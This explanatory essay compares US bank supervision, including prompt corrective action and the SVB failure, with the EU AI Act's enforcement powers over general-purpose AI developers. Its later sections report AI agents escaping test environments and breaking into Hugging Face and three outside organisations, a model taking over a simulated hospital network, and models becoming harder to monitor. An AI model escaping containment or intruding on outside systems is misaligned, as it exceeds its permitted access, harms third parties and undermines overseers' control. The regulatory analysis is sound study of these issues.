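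Deception law can also work against state regulation. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A refusal to help with hacking would be hard to call deceptive, though, since the user can see it.

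The clearest attempt to prevent a future injury came in a bankruptcy court. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had limited what minors could do on its service after a lawsuit over a child's suicide and investigations by several states. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections in any sale of the business because they feared a buyer could reverse these voluntary limits (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states had identified only "potential" violations, and there was no buyer yet.

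## Financial supervision: correcting the firm before it fails

The FTC investigates a company when something draws its attention, but bank supervisors examine every bank, whether or not anyone has complained. In the United States, examiners usually go through a small bank's books every 12 to 18 months. At a large bank, a dedicated team works all year, meeting managers and reading internal risk reports. If examiners find a weakness that could make the bank fail, they can make the bank fix it while every depositor can still withdraw in full.

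Governments give supervisors this much power because banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw in a day. When a bank fails, a public insurance fund repays depositors up to a limit, and frightened customers may withdraw their money from other banks. Regulators call the danger of one failure spreading through the financial system *systemic risk*, a term the EU AI Act later adopted for the most capable AI models.

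An American supervisor can act on its judgment of a bank's conduct or on a measured shortage of capital. Regulators can also bring a company that is not a bank under supervision because its failure would do great damage.

### Unsafe or unsound practices

Section 1818 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets a banking agency order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" or refrain from one it is about to begin. Congress created the power in 1966 without defining the phrase. John Horne, who chaired the agency for savings institutions, told Congress that it covered conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" whose "possible consequences" would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance fund. Courts have often used his description as the definition.

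Under Horne's wording a possible harm is enough, so judges have limited the power mainly by restricting the kind of harm that counts. In *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981), a regulator objected to the way a lender calculated interest on its loans, arguing that the public might lose confidence in the lender. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning because it would lead to "open-ended supervision". It held that unfair contracts were not the regulator's concern unless they threatened the lender's own finances. In *Frontier State Bank v. FDIC* (2012), by contrast, the Tenth Circuit upheld an order against an Oklahoma bank that borrowed for short periods to buy long-term mortgage securities, a strategy that can lose a lot of money when interest rates rise.

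To obtain a permanent order, the agency must charge the bank and prove the charge at a hearing inside the agency. The bank can then appeal to a federal court, which checks whether substantial evidence supports the findings. If the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent or weaken it before the hearing ends, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, without first persuading a judge as the CPSC would have to. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to suspend the order.

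Few cases get that far. Examiners usually send the bank a *matter requiring attention*, a confidential written finding that its board of directors must deal with.

### The 2026 definition

In October 2025 two federal bank supervisors proposed to define the phrase by regulation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The agencies adopted the definition on August 27, 2026, in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). It took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

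To count as unsafe or unsound, a practice must now be imprudent by generally accepted standards. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances already or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and the third federal bank supervisor, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

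The standard has therefore moved from Horne's "possible" harm to "likely" harm. Some commenters objected that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it, and that they will miss unlikely disasters. The agencies kept "likely" but refused to attach a number to it. After asking for views on thresholds such as 10% and 51%, they concluded that requiring examiners to produce figures would give "a false sense of precision". They added that "likely" need not mean more likely than not, and that the period examiners should consider depends partly on how large the harm would be.

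That gives examiners wide discretion. As with the FTC's test, an examiner who looks far enough ahead can call almost any serious weakness likely to cause harm, though a court that shares the Eleventh Circuit's doubts in *LabMD* may disagree.

The agencies also declined to write a burden of proof into the rule. Examiners must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain their conclusion to the bank, but they do not have to write down step-by-step probabilities, as a European product regulator does.

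Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention on less evidence than an order requires. They can do so if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. The foreseeable conditions need not be the most probable. According to the agencies, examiners in 2022 could have treated a steep rise in interest rates as foreseeable and issued a finding against any bank vulnerable to it. The OCC still expects to issue fewer findings, and thinks this will probably save banks more than $100 million a year. It concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, but considers this unlikely.

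In one significant retreat from their proposal, the agencies kept individual bankers under the older standard. One careless loan officer can seldom do material harm to a large bank, so under the proposed standard the officer would have escaped any penalty and could then have made the same bad loans at a smaller bank.

### Acting on capital ratios

Supervisors with discretion can delay acting. In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and more than a thousand eventually failed. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels.

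Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at the values in its accounts and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors do. *Common equity* is mostly the ordinary shareholders' money. *Tier 1* capital adds certain permanent preferred shares, and *total capital* adds items such as long-term debt that ranks behind deposits. Regulators compare these amounts with the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero. The *leverage ratio* compares tier 1 capital with all assets, whatever their risk.

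The eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories* gives the levels for national banks. The largest banks face an additional leverage test.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
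| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |

A bank is critically undercapitalised if its tangible equity is 2% of its total assets or less. To be in either of the top two categories, a bank must pass every test for that category.

Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million, which come to $800 million after risk-weighting. Its shareholders' equity is $68 million, and it has issued $16 million of long-term debt that counts towards total capital. Some property loans then go bad, and the bank writes off $25 million.

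| Measure | Before the loss | After the loss | Category after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 84/800 = 10.5% | 59/775 = 7.6% | Undercapitalised |
| Tier 1 | 68/800 = 8.5% | 43/775 = 5.5% | Undercapitalised |
| Common equity | 68/800 = 8.5% | 43/775 = 5.5% | Adequately capitalised |
| Leverage | 68/1,000 = 6.8% | 43/975 = 4.4% | Adequately capitalised |

The bank is now undercapitalised, although it still owns $43 million more than it owes and no depositor has lost anything. It must submit a plan to restore its capital, and it needs permission to expand. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a chapter of the agency's manual, explains that a bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan is treated as significantly undercapitalised. The regulator must then impose stronger measures, such as making the bank sell new shares or replace its managers.

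If the bank lost another $24 million, its equity would fall to $19 million, or 2% of its assets. The regulator would then normally have to place it under a receiver or conservator within 90 days, even though its accounts would still show more assets than debts. The FDIC explains that the purpose is to deal with failing banks at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund.

Congress and the agencies made a general forecast when they chose the capital ratios, so nobody has to forecast what will happen to a particular bank. The regulator only has to show that the bank has fallen below one of the ratios. The evidence comes mostly from the bank's own accounts, so a court has little to review.

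The OCC still uses some judgment alongside the ratios. After notice and a chance for a hearing, it can treat a bank as one capital category lower than its ratios indicate if the bank is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor rating for its management, assets, earnings or liquidity.

### MetLife and the question of likelihood

In the 2008 financial crisis the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurance group that no bank regulator fully supervised. Congress then created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer, for this supervision.

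MetLife was not in distress, but the council assumed for its analysis that it was, and asked how the damage would spread to the firms that dealt with it and to the markets where it would have to sell assets. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal trial court in Washington cancelled the designation. Her review was limited to whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, and she found that it was.

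In its 2012 guidance, the council had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it skipped this step without admitting that it had changed its approach. It also assumed that other firms' losses would be serious without properly estimating them, and it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court had faulted an agency for ignoring costs. MetLife argued that billions of dollars in extra costs could make it more vulnerable.

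The council had a reasonable argument on likelihood. The statute concerns what a company's distress could do, and a failure can look remote until shortly before it happens, as AIG's did. But if a regulator assumes the disaster, almost any very large company will look dangerous. The ruling did not settle the matter, because the judge held the council to its own guidance, which the council could rewrite. In 2019 it wrote both likelihood and costs into new guidance, and in 2023 it removed them. The government had dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court has ruled on either point.

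### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies in California, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it invested them mainly in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on March 10, when California's banking regulator closed the bank.

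SVB never triggered prompt corrective action. It counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022 because its capital ratios left out losses on bonds it had not sold. Those losses came to about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as the group's entire equity.

The examiners knew much more than the ratios showed. SVB had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. Twelve called for immediate attention. In the full list, which the Federal Reserve also published, six findings, all from November 2021, concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. Fifteen were about computer systems, data and suppliers. Only one, from November 2022, was about interest rates.

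SVB had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed weaknesses there in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but offered only advice until November 2022. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. Over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

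The examiners' ratings lagged behind their findings. They rated SVB's liquidity "strong" in May 2021, six months before they found six weaknesses in how the bank managed it. They considered lowering its governance rating that autumn, but officials in Washington postponed the rating so that the team could gather enough support for a downgrade, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The Fed did not lower the overall rating until August 2022, its inspector general found (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The Fed then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its problems, and the bank failed before receiving it.

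The 2023 review attributes the delay partly to a change in culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to "meet a higher burden of proof" before reaching conclusions, although no written policy required this. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also criticises the search for consensus and the habit of collecting more evidence when there was already enough.

The review also blames looser rules. In 2018 the Fed raised the size at which a bank faces its strictest supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Before SVB passed $100 billion, supervisors did not want to seem to be applying large-bank rules early. Afterwards a new team of about 20 people replaced one of about eight and needed time to get to know the bank.

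The Fed later hired an outside firm, Starling, to examine the failure again. In initial findings released in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff, and rejected deregulation as a cause (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who commissioned the review, had voted for the looser rules. Senators had complained about this in a February letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and said the new review might be designed to shift blame. The initial findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so they are not yet a strong reason to discard the 2023 explanation. Both reviews found that supervisors had the information and acted too slowly.

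Another criticism is that examiners focused on the wrong problems. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) likened their work to management consulting and argued that they should concentrate on core financial risks. The list of findings partly supports this, since fifteen concerned technology and suppliers and only one concerned interest rates. But examiners had also criticised the bank's liquidity, board and risk management, and SVB had not fixed those problems either.

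The OCC and FDIC cite SVB as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks, and think their standard for findings could have caught its problems in time. That may be true, but SVB's examiners had already issued plenty of findings and failed to escalate. A stricter test for formal orders could give hesitant examiners another reason to wait.

### Supervising AI developers as firms

Some of this could carry over to AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, instead of particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plan to this year. The paper leaves open what these companies would have to do, with options ranging from publishing their safety practices to accepting inspections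 as intensive as those at nuclear power stations.

Their main argument is that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers, similarly, must keep responding as users find new ways around safeguards. Some dangers also do not come from any one model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

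They also argue that models make poor triggers for regulation. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. If a law were instead triggered by dangerous abilities, developers could avoid it by not testing for them.

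Resident examiners would help with the model that took over a simulated hospital network, because they could see the developer's tests before release, when a fix is easiest and nobody has downloaded a copy. The estimated one-in-four chance of a successful attack within a year might not be "likely" enough for a formal order, but it could well meet the lower standard for a matter requiring attention. The examiners could then require better safeguards without proving that an attack was probable.

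However, under banking law a practice is unsafe if it threatens the bank's own finances or the insurance fund, and the judges in *Gulf Federal* refused to extend the test to harm to customers. An AI developer can be highly profitable while its model helps criminals attack hospitals, so lawmakers would have to write harm to outsiders into the test. They would also need something to replace the "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". Those standards rest on generations of experience with lending, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their methods change every few months.

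With a spending threshold, the regulator would avoid a case like MetLife's, because it would not have to prove that a particular developer was dangerous. But the threshold could create the same sudden jump that caught SVB's supervisors unprepared. Counting planned spending helps, since supervision can begin before the money is spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss smaller companies' models if dangerous abilities spread. They also note that governments lack technical expertise. Supervision can easily fall behind, as it did in banking, where the assets of American banks grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

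### Nothing like a capital ratio

An AI supervisor would have no equivalent of the 8% capital threshold. Every bank's capital can be measured in dollars, and it absorbs losses whatever their cause. Past failures give regulators some idea of how much is enough, and a bank that falls short knows it has to raise capital or shrink.

A test score has none of these advantages. Nobody can combine a success rate of six in ten on a simulated hospital with a score on a biology exam, or say whether three in ten would have been safe. There is no record of past AI disasters from which to work out the right level. If a model's safeguards fail, there is no reserve to absorb the harm. Developers have set their own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. This is rather like letting each bank choose its own ratio.

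A firm can also influence its own measurements. SVB changed an assumption when its model showed a breach, and an AI developer could choose an easier test or put less effort into bringing out what its model can do. A regulator could run the tests itself, but official measurements can also mislead, as SVB's capital ratios did.

One kind of ratio that would work for AI companies is a requirement that developers hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. As Shavell's model implies, this would give them a stronger reason to take care. It would not measure how dangerous an AI model is, and no realistic sum would cover the worst cases.

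Lawmakers could also copy the automatic part of prompt corrective action without measuring danger. For example, they could bar a developer from releasing new models if it left an urgent finding unresolved for a year. One of SVB's urgent findings dated from June 2020 and was still open when the bank failed. A similar rule for banks would have frozen SVB's growth from June 2021, when it was still expanding rapidly. But the finding was about computer security, which had little to do with why SVB failed.

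## The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold does not measure how dangerous a model is. American bank supervisors must step in when a bank's capital falls below a set ratio, but the European Commission must rely on other provisions, each with its own trigger, to restrict a model that exceeds the computing threshold. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles most of this work.

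| Power | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Articles 51 and 52) | More than 10^25 operations of training compute, or a Commission decision | Extra duties for the developer |
| Alert (Article 90) | Expert panel has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | The Commission may investigate |
| Information request (Article 91) | Need to check compliance | Documents and answers |
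| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | Access to the model for testing |
| Mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Stronger safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | "Necessary and appropriate" | The model leaves the market, wholly or partly |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

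Developers' duties began in August 2025, but according to Tech Policy Press, the Commission could investigate and punish breaches only from August 2, 2026.

### Which models count

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

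No single test measures this, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. About 25 models had crossed the threshold by 2025, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a critique of the Act by a legal scholar at Stockholm University. Another 10^24 operations would have made little difference to any of them, but the training compute of leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer that kept pace would go from 10^24 to 10^25 in about a year and a half.

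A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For instance, it might show that a poor training method wasted much of the computing and that the model is far behind the leading ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if its arguments fail.

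The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which could include a small but capable model like o1-mini. It considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. Carey objects that the Act does not explain how to weigh these criteria.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, as Nemko Digital sets out. A developer that skips a required risk assessment breaks the law whether or not its model is dangerous. The Commission can therefore prove a violation without forecasting harm, much as a data protection authority can when a company has no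 legal basis for processing personal data.

### From suspicion to a test

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. *Article 90* of the Act lets the panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion is a low standard, but the panel must describe the facts and give reasons, so a general worry about powerful AI would not be enough. The test in which a model took over a simulated hospital network would probably be enough, since the panel could name the model, the ability and the likely victims. An alert allows the European Commission to use its powers to investigate, but does not oblige it to act.

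The Commission can request information from developers without suspecting a violation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge whether developers are complying without reliable information about what their models can do. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer.

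If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Until August 2026, developers could refuse access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had granted the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers took effect.

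The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows several levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator sends requests to the model through the same kind of interface that customers use. At higher levels, the evaluator can obtain the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. An evaluator with the weights can try to remove the safeguards and find out what a determined attacker might get from the model. Even then, a test can miss an ability that the evaluator does not know how to bring out.

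The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging of the tests, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its model to pass them.

### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request three kinds of measure from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests.

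The first measure does not cover Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use this measure to order a developer to improve a poor risk assessment. It would have to evaluate the model and ask for safeguards, or fine the developer for the breach.

The standard for safeguards is moderate. The Commission needs a "concern", not a finding that harm is probable, but the concern must come from an evaluation, so a press report or an alert from the panel is not enough by itself. In the hospital example, the Commission could easily substantiate the ability by repeating the laboratory's test. The developer would then dispute whether the risk is systemic. On the earlier estimate, the model would lead to 0.3 successful attacks a year among all its users, and about one hospital every three years is hardly a significant impact on the EU market.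 The Commission could reply that the average hides the worst case, in which a competent criminal group uses the same method against dozens of hospitals in a week. It would have to show that such a campaign is realistically possible, and the test on one simulated network does not establish that.

Read literally, Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission take a model off the market whenever this is necessary and appropriate. This is the harshest measure, yet it has the loosest wording, with no mention of an evaluation, a concern or a systemic risk. It makes sense not to require an evaluation, because a developer could otherwise protect a dangerous model by refusing access to it. But a withdrawal is not "necessary" if better safeguards would be enough, and a court that followed *Pfizer* would expect a scientific assessment behind an order based on risk. In practice the Commission would probably need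 at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for safeguards, unless the developer had obstructed the investigation.

The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Accepting such an offer would save the Commission from having to prove in court that a risk is systemic.

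### Interim measures and fines

An evaluation can take months, and a dangerous model may be on sale in the meantime. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore allows the Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including ordering that a model be kept off the market. The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage, and make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

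In the hospital example, the 10% chance of a successful attack within four months was probably too low for an American judge applying *Winter*, but it could count as a risk of serious damage. The bigger obstacle is that Article 5(3) requires a breach. If the developer had never considered attacks on hospitals in its risk assessment, the omission could be the breach and the test result could show urgency. If it had assessed the risk properly and taken reasonable precautions, the Commission could not use Article 5(3), however dangerous the model was, and would have to rely on Article 93.

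To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can see the evidence, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read the most confidential documents. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

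A developer can challenge these decisions in the EU courts. The Act gives the judges unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of a fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. They would probably review the Commission's assessment of whether a model poses a systemic risk only for manifest error, as in *Pfizer*. The Commission therefore has more freedom to order a model's withdrawal based on a disputed forecast than to set the amount of a fine.

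### Industry's objections

In April 2026 the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) criticised a draft of the implementing regulation that gave developers as little as 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The association wanted at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days. That is short for a dispute about how to test a model, although the Commission can set a longer period or extend it on request.

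The association also objected to the 50-page limit on the reply, which the Commission kept. This complaint is weaker because the rules allow 4,700 characters per page, or about 40,000 words in all, and do not count evidence in annexes.

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission should ask for deep access only as a last resort. It also warned that switching off logs during testing would conflict with the developer's duty to keep its model secure, since logs help to detect theft. This concern is serious because a stolen copy of the weights could do more damage than the evaluation prevents. However, a developer that monitors the evaluation can undermine it. The association suggested running the tests in a controlled environment that keeps the logs. If someone other than the developer held them, this might protect both the model and the evaluation. The final text limits the switch-off to what the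 evaluation requires, but lets the Commission decide how much that is.

The most serious objection was that the Commission had no authority to create interim measures. The AI Act does not mention them for models, and an implementing regulation may only carry out the Act. The Commission can cite *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures that the governing regulation did not mention, because it could not otherwise do its job effectively. A developer could reply that the AI Act's legislators listed the available measures in Article 93 and chose not to include temporary ones. The result is hard to predict, and the first developer to receive an interim order will almost certainly raise the objection.

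CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives the developer no right to be heard. Article 94 of the AI Act partly addresses this by extending to model developers the hearing rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. But in an emergency, those rules let an authority act first and hear the company afterwards.

Civil society groups mostly wanted to keep the powers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the draft and recommended seven changes to make evaluations more rigorous and enforcement more effective.

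### The first requests

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Given how many companies received requests, the Commission was not accusing any one of them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

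OpenAI and Anthropic soon drew closer attention. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext.

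The companies then voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as retold in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

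In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

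The organisations that the agents broke into are known, so this is not a pure case of anticipatory enforcement. But the Commission can act without any of them complaining or proving a loss, and its questions are mainly about preventing another incident.

### Does the Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the model on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover the two incidents because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

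The answer may depend on which models were involved. The exclusion ends when a model goes on sale, so a company that tests a model its customers already use cannot rely on it. For an unreleased model, the Commission could argue instead that the Act already imposes some duties before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that a developer has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will be among the most advanced. A developer would answer that this is a specific exception, and that nothing similar extends the duty to assess risks to unreleased models.

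Article 2(8) also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape well, even though the agents reached real systems.

The Commission would be safest treating the incidents as evidence rather than as the breach itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk and must assess and reduce the risks of those models. If an investigation showed that the same weak containment or monitoring affected the models on sale, the Commission could act on that without deciding how far the exclusion goes.

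An agent that breaks out of its test environment can hurt the public before anyone can buy the model, so the exclusion cannot rest on the assumption that models are harmless until they are sold. A developer's most capable models are also often unreleased. But the Act is meant to encourage cybersecurity testing, and if the Commission fined companies for what went wrong in tests, they might test or disclose less, leaving regulators knowing less about dangerous abilities. Penalizing careless containment, rather than the bad result of a test, would reduce this problem.

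The companies could also argue that a fine would be retroactive punishment, because both had disclosed the incidents by the end of July and the power to fine took effect on August 2. The Commission would have to show that the breach continued into August, for instance because a company had not yet corrected its risk assessment. The companies' duties already applied in July, so the date matters less if the Commission only asks them to change their practices.

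### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Carey argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty. In his view, legislators did not know what harm general-purpose models would cause and left the question open in the law. Financial regulators can study past crises, such as that of 2008. For AI models, "systemic risk" covers anything from a cyberattack to the erosion of democracy, and there is little experience of any of these harms.

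The first consequence, he argues, is that the law depends on unsettled science. His example is an EU rule on mesh size in fishing nets, which was meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the rule because catching the large fish left behind fish that were less likely to grow large. The 10^25 threshold could become outdated in the same way. A model below it may be dangerous, especially if the developer uses less computing in training and more when the model answers questions, and a model above it may be harmless.

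Carey is right that the threshold is a poor measure of danger. But crossing it only obliges a developer to assess its model and report to the Commission, and a crude number can be good enough to decide whom to examine. The threshold also gives more certainty than he acknowledges, since a developer can calculate its training compute before training starts. Vagueness matters much more under Article 93, where the Commission must show a systemic risk to require safeguards and the Act does not specify how large that risk must be.

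Carey also argues that the Act lets developers help define the risks they create. They assess their own models and helped draft the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance. He predicted that this would favour risks that engineers can measure. A draft of the code moved threats to fundamental rights onto a list that developers need only consider. The systemic risks that the Commission named when enforcement began include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Fortune (2026). The list partly answers the charge of emptiness, since developers can hardly claim not to have expected questions about hacking. It also gives some support to Carey's prediction, because a laboratory can test for most of these risks.

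He also criticises the Act's distinction between a model and a system, meaning a finished product built on a model. A company that builds a product on a systemic-risk model has few duties unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as certain uses in healthcare, even though the product is what people use. This is a significant gap for AI agents, because the tools and permissions a company gives an agent largely determine what damage it can do. In May 2026, while the EU was still negotiating amendments to the Act, Christoph reported that these would make the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems a developer builds on its own model. That would cover the agents OpenAI or Anthropic sell, but not the many that other companies build with their models.

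### Too few staff?

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer cannot change its regulator by opening an office in another country, as OpenAI in effect did when it set up in Ireland. The disadvantage is that enforcement depends on one small team. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. He describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and says outside experts who can test such models are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

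The shortage has not stopped the Commission from opening cases quickly. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act within months, and opening a case against OpenAI or Anthropic around the turn of the year would be a similar pace. But none of the early proceedings against platforms led to a fine in the first year, and investigating an AI model may take more technical work than investigating a platform's moderation.

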